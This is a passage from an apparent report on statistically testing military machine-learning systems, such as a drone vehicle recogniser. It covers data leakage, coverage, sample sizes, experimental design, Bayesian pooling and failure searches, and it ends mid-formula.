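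The Department of Defense advises against requiring that a system "detects targets as well as humans", because this could refer to the best analyst or the average one, and to typical performance or the worst lapses. People's performance also varies a great deal, especially in the sort of task that programmes hand to AI. Still, the people now doing the job are the obvious standard, and a test team can make the comparison precise. It might give twelve analysts from the units that will use the recogniser the same images as the machine, under their usual time pressure, and require the recogniser to match the median analyst in each type of terrain. A common mistake is to compare the machine with analysts who had only three seconds per image, or with experts who had all day.

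Without the words "in each type of terrain", a recogniser that is weak in woodland could still meet the pass mark. If 80 per cent of the test images show open ground, where recall is 0.95, and 20 per cent show woodland, where it is 0.45, overall recall is 0.85. The recogniser passes even though it misses more than half the vehicles in woodland. Applying the pass mark separately to each terrain would reveal this, but it requires enough target images in each one to trust the result.

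People disagree about how firmly to fix these numbers. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), wants programme offices, testers and operators to keep revising the measures together, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. The Department of Defense also expects trade-offs, in which a system falls short on one requirement, exceeds another, and can still do the mission. Suppose the recogniser reaches a recall of only 0.83 but raises false alarms on 0.5 per cent of empty images instead of 2 per cent. A sensible team would try a lower threshold before rejecting the recogniser. But a programme that can revise its pass marks can also revise them to fit a disappointing result. As a safeguard, the team records the change, the reason and who agreed to it, and then applies the new mark to images that nobody has yet used for scoring.

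### Keeping the test data independent

The manual on operational testing distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the model on the training set and use the validation set to compare versions and adjust settings. Developers and government testers share a test set for measuring the finished model. The independent test set shares no items with the others, and the developers never see it.

Keeping the independent test set secret guards against luck as well as cheating. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true recall of 0.82, and score them all on the same 200 target images. Chance will push scores up or down by about 0.03. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically score about 0.87 and appear to pass. Real versions share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always favours the vendor. An independent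 set removes it, as long as testers use the set sparingly. If they tell the vendor after each round which images the recogniser missed, the vendor will fix those errors, and after a few rounds the independent set will become another validation set. The Department of Defense wants a trusted agent to help maintain the test sets and the independent set to grow over time.

Leakage is the accidental passage of information from the training data into the test, and it can happen even when the two sets share no items. Suppose a drone circles forty parked trucks for half an hour, taking one picture a second. A developer shuffles the 1,800 pictures and sets aside a fifth for testing. No picture is in both sets, but about 345 of the 360 test pictures have a neighbour in the training set, taken one second earlier or later and showing the same trucks on the same ground. The recogniser could score 0.97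 on the test pictures by memorising the field, but only 0.75 at the next field. To prevent this, testers need to divide the data by flight, and preferably also by site and by individual vehicle. The usual sign of leakage is a large drop from the vendor's score to the score on a new flight.

### Representative data, rare cases and data cards

Data scientists normally want test data to resemble the field statistically. The Department of Defense thinks this is insufficient for many military uses, and possibly counterproductive, because the system has to work in very rare events. If one field image in 500 contains a decoy, a representative sample of 2,000 images will contain about four, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The team would do better to collect 200 decoy images, report the decoy result separately, and weight it by how rare decoys are in the field when estimating the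 unit's false alarms in a normal month.

Having too few images with nothing of interest in them also causes problems. The department's guidebook calls one version "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes and too few without them finds giraffes where there are none. Photographers on a test range point their cameras at vehicles, so almost every picture has a vehicle in it. A recogniser trained on these pictures may see trucks in empty fields, and a test set from the same photographers will contain too few empty fields to reveal the error.

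Labels also need checking. If people wrongly labelled four civilian lorries as military among 100 supposed targets, a perfect recogniser would score 0.96, and one that had learned the labellers' mistake would score 1.00. Having two people independently label a sample of images and then reviewing their disagreements is tedious, but it catches many of these errors.

Much of the necessary information belongs in two documents that the Department of Defense requires in a programme's test strategy. A data card describes a dataset: where it came from, how people collected and labelled it, what it is for, and which decisions might affect the model. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, limits and measured performance in various conditions. Suppose the recogniser's data card lists 60,000 images from three sites, all taken between May and August. A tester can tell from this that the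 recogniser was not trained on images of snow. A bad card might describe the same images only as covering "diverse operational conditions". Even a detailed card is the developer's own account, so testers should check it against a few hundred randomly chosen images.

### Counting the combinations

A data set can have gaps even if its data card lists summer, winter, woodland and towns. For example, all the winter images may come from open ground. Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, finds such gaps by counting which combinations appear in the data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains that most software failures come from interactions between only a few parameters. Testers therefore check that the data contain every pair of values, rather than every combination of all the factors.

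Take three factors from the invented envelope: terrain (open, woodland, town), weather (clear, rain, snow) and altitude (low for 200 to 400 metres, high for 400 to 600). Suppose the images fall into seven groups: open-clear-low, open-clear-high, open-rain-low, open-snow-low, woodland-clear-low, town-clear-low and town-rain-high. Each of the eight values appears somewhere, so a tester who checked one factor at a time would find nothing missing. Counting pairs gives a different picture:

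| Pair of factors | Possible pairs | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and weather | 9 | 6 | Woodland-rain, woodland-snow, town-snow |
| Terrain and altitude | 6 | 5 | Woodland-high |
| Weather and altitude | 6 | 5 | Snow-high |
| Total | 21 | 16 | 5 |

Coverage is 16 ÷ 21, or 76 per cent. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, because the team can use it to decide what to photograph. One flight over snowy woodland at 500 metres supplies three of the five missing pairs. Images of rainy woodland and a snowy town supply the other two.

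With so few factors, there are only 18 full combinations, so counting pairs saves little work, but it saves more as the envelope grows. Six factors with five values each give 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs, and every image contains 15 of those pairs. The team also has to remove impossible pairs, such as snow in a tropical theatre, or coverage can never reach 100 per cent.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to compare two datasets by measuring the share of pairs in one that are absent from the other. If the seven groups above were the training data and a test set contained all 21 pairs, 5 of the 21 test pairs (24 per cent) would be new to the recogniser. A result of zero would mean that the test set contained no unfamiliar pairs.

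They tried this on handwritten digits, training a network on 9,000 upright images and testing it on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. They described every image by four factors, such as which digit it showed and how dark it was, then separated the images containing at least one pair of factor values that was absent from the upright digits. At 45 degrees, the network classified 18 per cent of these images correctly, against 49 per cent of the rest. At 15 degrees, the figures were 81 and 96 per cent. Unfamiliar pairs therefore identified the harder images, which can help a tester choose what to test.

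The same experiment shows that the overall percentage can mean little. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, while the share of new pairs in the rotated images stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. The opposite measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, did rise as accuracy fell. At 90 degrees, the network correctly classified only 21 per cent of the images even when all their pairs were familiar. Low coverage is good evidence that nobody knows whether a system works, but high coverage is no evidence that it does.

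The choice of factors matters even more. One of the four factors in the digit experiment was an image's position on a map, drawn by a second network, that placed similar images close together. When Cody and colleagues left this factor out, the relation between coverage and error disappeared, because the other three barely changed when a digit was rotated. They say their results refute earlier critics, who had found no link between coverage and errors. But those critics had measured coverage of the units inside a network rather than its inputs, so both findings can be correct. The factors chosen for the recogniser should plausibly affect whether it can see a truck. A team could cover every pair of day of the week and drone serial number, reaching 100 per cent, without learning anything about how well the recogniser works.

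This method requires dividing continuous quantities into bands, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes, and the bands can also hide a failure. The hypothetical recogniser described earlier did well at 300 and 500 metres and badly at 400. With bands of 200 to 400 and 400 to 600 metres, a test could cover both bands without a single picture from near 400. The count is also the same whether a pair has one image or a thousand. A team has to set a minimum number of images for each pair, based on how precisely it needs to know the recall there.

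### Synthetic data

If the team cannot get pictures of tanks in snowy woodland before the test, it can make some by painting snow onto summer photographs, blending real images, or rendering whole scenes in a simulator. The simulator must then be validated too. The Department of Defense allows synthetic data in every set, including the independent one, but requires the test plan to identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

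The recogniser may respond to something in the artificial images that people do not notice. For example, if a renderer draws a slightly crisp edge around every vehicle, the recogniser could learn that crisp edges mean targets, and so do very well on rendered tanks but fail on real ones. The department observes that neither developers nor operators usually know in advance which features of the data will matter, so they cannot approve the images just by inspecting them.

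One check it recommends is to run principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways a set of images varies, separately on the real and synthetic images. If the real snow scenes vary mostly in brightness and the synthetic ones mostly in camera angle, the generator is probably faulty. A match is weaker evidence that the generator is sound, because the method concentrates on the largest patterns and could miss the crisp edge, which may be very small.

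Comparing scores on real and synthetic images of the same conditions is more informative than pooling them, even if real images are scarce. Suppose the recogniser has a recall of 0.93 on 800 synthetic images of vehicles in snow and 0.71 on 200 real ones. The gap shows that the synthetic images are too easy. Pooling all 1,000 gives a recall of 0.89, which passes, but a team that reports only this figure is reporting a result that depends mostly on the synthetic images. The comparison is worthless if the vendor used the same generator to make its training images, because the recogniser will have learned patterns specific to that generator.

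### When the contract withholds data or the model

Most of these checks require things the vendor owns. Testers need the training data, or a good description of it, to measure leakage or unfamiliar pairs, and they need a copy of the model to run thousands of stored images through it. The Department of Defense tells testers to help programme managers get both into the contract, along with the training methods. Vendors have a fair reason to resist, because their data and trained models may be most of their business's value.

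If the vendor supplies the model but no training data, testers can still measure recall on their own images, but they cannot show that those images are new to the model. Taking new photographs after training has finished partly solves this. The vendor cannot have trained on those photographs, although it may have trained on others of the same range and the same trucks. A vendor that will not release its images might still release a table counting them by pairs of conditions. If the table is accurate, testers can use it to calculate which pairs in the test are unfamiliar to the model.

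Withholding the model hampers testing more. Suppose the recogniser arrives in a sealed pod under the drone's wing, and testers see only the flags on the analyst's screen. With a copy of the model, they could have run 10,000 stored images in an afternoon. Instead they have to fly past real vehicles and may collect 200 target images on a good day, all in that day's weather. If the system misses a truck, they can't tell whether the camera, the image compression, the model or the display was at fault, or predict whether the miss will recur at another site. In these cases the department advises testing the whole system for the machine learning weaknesses described earlier and making more use of simulation.

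Suppliers charge for access to their data and models, and the government has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. The department suggests inviting bids with different levels of access, so that the programme office can compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing it would otherwise need. For example, one bidder might charge $2 million more for the training images and a copy of the model. If testing without them would take forty more days of flying at $100,000 a day, buying them would save $2 million overall.

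## Deciding how many trials are needed

Testing time is expensive, so a test team has to work out in advance how many trials will answer its question. *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) reviews the Pentagon's attempts to do this. The review, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre the Pentagon funds, describes substantial progress in the use of statistics but "minimal" progress on AI. The standard methods are older than machine learning. Some carry over unchanged, while others depend on assumptions that may not hold for learned models.

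### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose the invented recogniser sometimes flags a clearly marked ambulance as a military truck, and the commander will accept this error for at most 5 per cent of ambulances. In the simplest test, the team runs the recogniser on ambulance images and passes it only if it flags none of them.

Call the true failure rate p and the number of images n. The chance of handling one image correctly is 1 − p, so the chance of handling all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the results are independent. The team wants a recogniser exactly at the 5 per cent limit to have little chance of passing, say no more than α = 0.05. It therefore needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest n that will do:

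n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, which the team rounds up to 59. Stricter limits need many more images:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, all without failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed. Schenkelberg (2015), a reliability engineer, calls the method "success testing" and gives the example of a supplier that puts 22 samples through simulated shipping without a failure. By the formula, that result supports a claim, at 90 per cent confidence, that no more than about 10 per cent would fail.

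The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A recogniser that wrongly flags 5 per cent of ambulances would pass this test about one time in twenty, and a worse one would pass less often. The chance that a recogniser that has passed is good enough may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good the recogniser was likely to be before the test.

Test images can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the team has 300 ambulance images, ten from each of 30 flights. Images from one flight share the same light and ground, and often the same ambulance, so the recogniser tends to get them all right or all wrong. The usual correction is to divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per flight and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. If r is 0.3, the 300 images count as 300 ÷ 3.7, or about 81 independent ones. That is enough for the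 5 per cent limit but far too few for the 1 per cent limit.

### Confidence and power

A small test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A recogniser that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ambulances has a fifth of the error rate the commander allows. Its chance of getting through 59 images without a failure is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 per cent, so the team would reject it nearly half the time.

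Every test risks passing bad equipment and failing good equipment. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a defence reliability manual, calls the first the customer's risk and the second the supplier's risk, and notes that removing them would take an infinitely long test. Confidence measures protection against the customer's risk, and is 100 per cent minus the chance that a system right at the limit will pass. Power is the chance that the test will pass a system that is better than the limit by a stated amount. More generally, it is the chance that a test will detect a real difference.

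The team can raise power without giving up confidence by testing more images and allowing a few failures. For a limit of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the figures are:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true failure rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Each step costs about thirty more images and adds less power than the step before.

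With very few trials, a system must be far more reliable than required to have a good chance of passing. The National Research Council calculated how much more for a requirement of 81 per cent reliability, tested at only 80 per cent confidence. With eight trials, the system must succeed in all of them, and it needs a true reliability of 97 per cent to have about a four in five chance of doing so. With 400 trials, a true reliability of about 84 per cent is enough.

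Instead of doing these calculations, testers have often followed a rule of thumb and tested for three times the required average time between failures. If the test allows no failures, passing it gives 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the requirement, but a system that runs twice as long between failures as required would pass only 22 per cent of the time. Wojton and colleagues observe that the rule follows from setting these two risks very high, which most of its users have not consciously chosen to do. Counting hours also suits software less well than engines, because software does not wear out. The Department of Defense warns that errors in learned models are unpredictable in both timing and size, so the usual failure-rate models do not describe them.

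Comparing two systems takes more trials than checking one against a fixed limit. The Army tested whether crews hit more targets with the Longbow Apache helicopter than with the older Apache. The testers chose 90 per cent confidence and 90 per cent power to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. They cautiously assumed that the older helicopter would hit half the time, because that rate requires the largest test, and arrived at about 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter. By the same formula, detecting an improvement of five points would take about 1,300 each. Each mock battle supplied several of these opportunities, so the testers also had to consider whether they were independent of one another.

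There is nothing special about 95 or 90 per cent confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 5 per cent takes 32 trials without failure at 80 per cent confidence and 90 at 99 per cent. The National Research Council wanted the Pentagon to choose the size of a test by weighing the cost of more trials against the consequences of the two possible mistakes. It admitted that this is difficult when those consequences include soldiers' deaths. It found that programmes that could not afford the calculated number of trials negotiated with the testers and usually ended up with a much smaller test.

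### Spreading trials over several conditions

These calculations give a single figure for the whole system, without showing where it is weak. In *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation told the services to stop sizing most operational tests this way. A calculation based on the overall average depends only on the number of trials, so it gives a badly planned test the same score as a good one with the same number of trials. He wanted testers to calculate the power to detect differences between conditions instead. He made an exception when a system must meet a fixed threshold or testers can't vary the conditions.

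Design of experiments means choosing those conditions by statistical rules. The basic layout is a factorial design, which tests every combination of a few values of each factor. Suppose the team has 400 images of military vehicles and wants to know how terrain, weather and altitude affect recall. With two values of each factor there are eight combinations, and each gets 50 images. The invented recogniser flags this many:

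| Conditions | 300 metres | 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Open ground, snow | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Woodland, clear | 44 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Woodland, snow | 32 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

With a factorial design, the team measures the effect of snow by comparing all 200 clear images with all 200 snowy ones, and it can reuse the same 400 images for terrain and for altitude. The team could instead start from open ground in clear weather at 300 metres and change one factor at a time. That requires four sets of 100 images, so each comparison would use only 200 of the 400. At 95 per cent confidence, the power to detect a drop in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 is about 80 per cent with the factorial design and about 50 per cent when changing one factor at a time, which would take 800 images to reach the same power.

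The factorial design also shows when two conditions together lower recall by more than the sum of their separate effects. Recall is 0.93 on open ground in clear weather, 0.89 on open ground in snow, and 0.87 in woodland in clear weather. In snowy woodland it is 0.63. A team that changed one factor at a time would never have tested that combination, and would have predicted 0.83 by subtracting both losses from 0.93.

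Testers need fewer trials if they assume more about how the results are related. The National Research Council gives the example of a fictitious missile fired once at each of four distances, with and without smoke. If testers assume nothing about how the eight results are related, each estimate rests on a single shot. If they assume that smoke adds the same amount to the miss at every distance, the variance of each estimate (a measure of its random error) falls by more than a third. If they also assume that the miss grows in a straight line with distance, the variance falls by at least half, so they could get the same precision from about half as many shots. But if an assumption is wrong, the estimates will be precise but wrong, and a small test may not provide enough data to reveal the error.

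Covering every pair of conditions, the method described earlier for finding gaps in data, is a poor substitute for this. DOT&E considers such designs unsuitable in most cases for measuring how performance varies, because they have too little statistical power. It does consider them useful for software that gives the same output every time, where one trial is enough to expose a faulty combination.

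### Interpolation and learned models

In the factorial test, recall was 0.84 at 300 metres and 0.82 at 500. No trials were flown at 400 metres, but a tester would naturally estimate recall there at about 0.83. Design of experiments relies on this kind of interpolation. DOT&E expects fairly simple curves to be adequate for most systems, because a few factors and their simpler combinations usually account for most of the variation. It is much more wary of predictions beyond the tested range, where it says the method offers no "magical" help.

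With machine learning, even predictions inside the tested range are doubtful. The Department of Defense points out that design of experiments assumes that performance changes continuously between tested points and that the scatter at those points shows how large the errors between them could be. Learned models may violate both assumptions, so the method tends to make them look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

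If the invented recogniser finds only six vehicles in ten at 400 metres, as in the first example of its unpredictability, the team cannot learn this from the 400 images, because they were all taken at two other heights. Taking 1,600 images at those same two heights would halve the margin of error, but it would also make the team more confident in a figure that is wrong for 400 metres.

The team could instead choose a random height between 200 and 600 metres for each image. About 40 of the 400 images would then come from within 20 metres of the weak spot, and the overall recall would correctly reflect it. The zero-failure formula has the same advantage, because it needs a random sample of the conditions of use but does not require neighbouring conditions to behave alike. However, the 40 images near the weak spot would be spread over different terrain and weather, and the team might not notice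 what they had in common. A narrower weak spot would be even harder to find.

The department still considers design of experiments suitable for assessing average performance. To find the worst performance, it recommends deliberately searching for failures between the tested points. Three months after that warning, the Department of Defense (2025) again recommended designed experiments in its guidebook on modelling and simulation, but cautioned that the choice of design determines what testers can learn.

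### Combining results from different stages

By the time operational testing starts, the contractor and the developmental testers have usually run many trials of their own. Ignoring these trials wastes information, but adding them all up treats a contractor's trial in good weather as equal to a soldier's trial in bad weather. Bayesian methods let testers use the earlier results without giving them all equal weight. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by a group of universities working for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes how testers start with a prior, a probability distribution describing what they know before a test. They combine it with the new data using the likelihood, a function that relates the data to the unknown quantity. The result, called the posterior,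 can serve as the prior for the next stage. If the system or the conditions have changed between stages, testers give the earlier results less weight.

The arithmetic is simple for hits and misses. Suppose the invented recogniser flagged 180 of 200 target images in the contractor's test, 85 of 100 in developmental testing and 39 of 50 in operational testing. A tester who knows nothing in advance can start with a prior worth one hit and one miss, then add the hits and misses from each stage. To give the contractor's test a weight of 10 per cent, the tester counts it as 18 hits and 2 misses.

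| Weight of earlier tests | Hits | Misses | Estimated recall | Range with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Contractor 10%, developmental 50% | 100.5 | 21.5 | 0.82 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| Full weight | 305 | 47 | 0.87 | 0.83 to 0.90 |

The pass mark is 0.85, so the recogniser passes only if the earlier tests count in full. The full-weight estimate also has the narrowest range, so it looks the most trustworthy. But recall fell at every stage, from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.78, which suggests that the three tests were not measuring the same thing. If the contractor's images had leaked from the training data, the right weight for them would be zero. More operational trials would eventually outweigh a bad prior, but 50 trials cannot outweigh 300. A team should therefore fix and justify the weights before it sees the operational results, so that nobody can choose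 them to make the recogniser pass.

Combining data has worked well for vehicle reliability. The Army's Stryker comes in ten versions, some of which had no failures in testing. Wojton and colleagues report that pooling results across versions and test stages gave more precise estimates, even for the versions with no failures. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center also found a benefit when it compared several Bayesian methods on the Stryker, but stressed that the results were defensible only if testers could justify their assumptions.

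Even the definition of a failure can differ between stages of testing. Three companies competed to build the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, and only one met the reliability goal by the operational test. According to Wojton and colleagues, that company had judged its earlier results by the operational testers' scoring rules, so it knew which faults to fix first. Retraining a learned model after earlier tests is another reason to give their results less weight.

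### Failures too rare to count

Suppose 200 teams of analysts use the recogniser and together process images of 50 ambulances a day. After 299 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 1 per cent, which would mean one wrongly flagged ambulance every two days. After 2,995 trials without a failure, there could still be one every 20 days. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 would take 29,956 images without a failure, as many as the teams process in about 20 months. A limit of one in a million would take nearly three million images, or 164 years at the same rate.

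A simulator could produce three million ambulances much faster, but a perfect score would limit the failure rate only for simulated ambulances.

A recogniser with a low overall failure rate can also fail every time in a rare condition. If it flags every ambulance with snow on its roof, and one ambulance in 1,000 has snow on its roof, a random sample of 299 ambulances has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them. After retraining the recogniser, the team has to restart the count of trials unless it is willing to assume that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

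No practical number of trials can show that a single learned model fails less than once in a million uses. If a rare failure would be intolerable, the team needs other evidence. For some models, mathematical methods can put a limit on the worst error. A second check can also help. Suppose the recogniser passes 2,995 trials and analysts reject all 59 false ambulance flags that the team plants among their images. Together, these 3,054 trials support a combined failure rate of no more than about one in 20,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Testing the combination directly would take roughly 60,000 trials. The shorter method works only if the analysts' mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's, and an ambulance half hidden under camouflage netting may well fool both.

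## Searching for the conditions in which the system fails

Testing a system on a random sample of the conditions a unit will meet shows how often it works. To find where it fails, a test team has to search deliberately. The search methods range from blurring copies of stored photographs to proving theorems about a neural network, and each misses some kinds of failure.

### Average and worst-case performance

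Suppose developers offer two versions of the invented recogniser. Version A has an average recall of 0.90, but only 0.40 in its worst combination of conditions. Version B has an average of 0.87 and a worst case of 0.75. A unit that photographs the same roads every morning might prefer A, because if it misses a truck on Monday, it will probably find it on Tuesday. A unit hunting rocket launchers would prefer B, because the enemy chooses where to hide them and may discover the conditions in which A performs worst.

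Developers trade off the average error against the largest error during training, sometimes without realising it. If training minimises the average error, the model can improve by getting slightly better at thousands of ordinary images and much worse at a few odd ones. Developers can minimise the largest error instead, but the average then usually gets worse. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to examine both errors early in development.

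Testers also can't calculate a learned model's worst error from its ordinary ones. If a laser rangefinder's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly their typical size) of 2 metres, an error of more than 10 metres will occur less than once in a million readings. A learned model that estimates distance from a photograph could have the same standard deviation and still be wrong by 100 metres once in 10,000 readings. The department warns that extreme errors are not unusual in learned models, especially for inputs unlike most of the training data.

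A search for the worst case deliberately picks unrepresentative conditions, so the team has to exclude its results from the system's average performance. If the search finds 200 difficult images and the recogniser misses 120 of them, its recall on those images is 0.40, but that figure is not an estimate of its recall in the field.

### Sweeps and bisection

In a sweep, the team starts from ordinary conditions and increases one stress in even steps. To test blur, it could take 200 sharp images of targets, blur copies in software by 0 to 8 pixels in steps of 0.25, and plot recall at each of the 33 levels. The curve shows the whole decline, including any unexpected dips. But a sweep varies only one factor, so it would miss a failure like the one in snowy woodland, which occurs only when two conditions combine. Sweeping every combination is impractical, since six factors with 33 levels each give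 about 1.3 billion combinations.

Often the team mainly wants the failure boundary, which here is the blur at which recall drops below the pass mark of 0.85. Bisection finds it with far fewer tests. The team starts with one level at which the recogniser passes and one at which it fails, tests the level halfway between, and keeps the half that still has a pass at one end and a failure at the other. The invented recogniser passes with no blur and fails at 8 pixels:

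| Test | Blur (pixels) | Recall on 200 targets | Result | Boundary now between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.77 | Fail | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | Pass | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.88 | Pass | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.83 | Fail | 3 and 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 0.86 | Pass | 3.25 and 3.5 |

Each test halves the interval, so five tests reduce it to 8 ÷ 2⁵, or 0.25 pixels. The sweep needs 33 tests for the same resolution. The result contradicts the programme's operating envelope, which specifies adequate recall up to 6 pixels.

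The interval looks more precise than it is. With 200 targets and a recall near 0.85, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a measured recall can easily be off by 5 points. Near the boundary, recall falls by about one point for every tenth of a pixel, so the true boundary could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 3.8 pixels. The team should report it as a range.

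Bisection also never returns to a half it has discarded, so it can't correct an early mistake. A recogniser with a true recall of 0.86 would score below 0.85 on 200 targets about three times in ten. If that happened at a blur of 3 pixels, every later test would use less blur than the real boundary. Using 1,000 targets when a score is close to 0.85 cuts the standard error to about 1.1 percentage points.

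More seriously, the method assumes that recall declines steadily as blur increases. Suppose the recogniser fails at 1 pixel and recovers by 1.5, perhaps because of a quirk in its training images. The team would miss this failure, because it tests nothing lower once the recogniser has passed at 2 pixels. A sweep would reveal the failure and show where the curve bends most sharply.

### Failures in scattered pockets

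A radio signal fades with distance, so a radio fails beyond a certain range. A learned model can also fail in pockets well inside its operating envelope, as the hypothetical recogniser did at 400 metres. Even a pocket that is not narrow can be hard to find. One that covers a tenth of the range of each of three factors, such as altitude, blur and the height of the sun, fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of the envelope. There is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 random trials all miss it. But if 200 teams of analysts each receive 125 images a day, spread evenly over the envelope, about 25 of those images will fall inside the pocket each day.

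One test image from a pocket of conditions in which the recogniser fails is not enough to reveal the pocket. A recogniser with a recall of 0.85 misses about 150 of 1,000 target images anyway, and the miss from the pocket looks like the others. To tell them apart, the team could take ten more images in nearly the same conditions as each miss. In ordinary conditions, the recogniser should flag about eight or nine of the ten. If it flags three or fewer, chance is a poor explanation, because with a recall of 0.85 and independent results this would happen in only about one in 7,000 groups of ten.

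Labelling often limits how many images a team can use. Metamorphic testing does not need labels because it checks whether the recogniser's answer changes as it should when an image is altered. A tester may know how the answer should change without knowing the answer itself. For example, brightening a photograph slightly or turning it through 90 degrees should not affect whether the recogniser flags it. The team can run the recogniser on 50,000 unlabelled images and their altered copies, and collect the pairs with different results. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called DeepTest that automatically searches for difficult cases by varying brightness, contrast, position, size and rotation.

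Metamorphic testing has two limitations. If the recogniser misses a truck in both the original image and the altered copy, its results are consistent and it passes the test. Someone also has to decide how much alteration is fair, because nobody could see a truck in an image that has been darkened enough.

### Adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling extends the idea behind bisection to many factors at once. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built an adaptive sampling tool to plan tests of unmanned vehicles. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works.

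The tester lists the factors to vary, their ranges, and the scores that matter. A program runs a first batch of simulations spread across those ranges, then fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score for any untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program chooses the next tests by combining the predicted slope of the score with the uncertainty. A steep slope suggests a boundary between different outcomes, and uncertainty is greatest far from any earlier test. The program needs both because it would keep testing a boundary it had already found if it used only the slope, and would spread the tests evenly if it used only the uncertainty. It runs the most promising tests, refits the surrogate and repeats. At the end, it gives the tester pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes.

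The engineers first tried this on mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew. With two factors, the search covered nearly all of the boundary with less than half the samples needed when sampling evenly. But the number of samples needed rises quickly with more factors. In his dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) reports that an improved version needed fewer than 1,000 samples to cover 90 per cent of the boundary with two factors, but more than 10,000 with three. When he added factors that had no effect on the score, the search soon did little better than sampling evenly. He largely fixed this by having the program estimate how much each factor mattered and shrink the range of the unimportant ones.

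Mullins then tried a harder problem, in which a simulated underwater vehicle had to survey three areas, transmit its data and return without hitting anything. He varied 18 factors, including the tide, the positions of obstacles and the time allowed for transmission. He submitted a million runs chosen by even sampling, of which about 850,000 were valid, and a million chosen adaptively, of which about 883,000 were valid. Compared with even sampling, the adaptive search put a 20 per cent smaller share of its samples on the most common type of boundary and at least 50 per cent larger shares on the rarer types. Its samples were also about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average.

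These gains are useful but modest for a million simulated missions. Nobody knew the vehicle's true boundaries, so Mullins could not say what share of them the search had found.

Real vehicles also behave differently from run to run. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added random currents and navigation drift to the simulation and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule on the third. The boundary between outcomes had become a band, as it did with blur. In further trials on mathematical functions, the adaptive search lost its advantage as the band widened, until it sampled as evenly as the method it was meant to outperform.

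They fixed this by replacing pass-or-fail results with continuous measurements, such as how close the vehicle came to a waypoint. The boundaries they found this way did not move even when the vehicle navigated so poorly that it consistently missed its target. This showed that its decisions were stable and its navigation was at fault. The equivalent for the invented recogniser is to record the score it gives each image. A truck whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 is still a hit if the threshold is 0.50, but the drop shows that a boundary is near.

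These results do not show how well adaptive sampling would work on an image recogniser. The simulated vehicle followed written rules, which its designers had deliberately made imperfect so that there would be failure boundaries to find. A surrogate predicts performance in untested conditions from nearby results, and this interpolation can fail for learned models. If no early sample falls within a narrow range of conditions where the system fails, the surrogate will predict good performance there and the program may never test it. A sensible team would reserve perhaps a third of its tests for conditions chosen at random.

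### Adaptive stress testing

A system that acts over time may fail only after a particular sequence of events, such as a gust of wind followed by a late command. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely such sequence in a simulator. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

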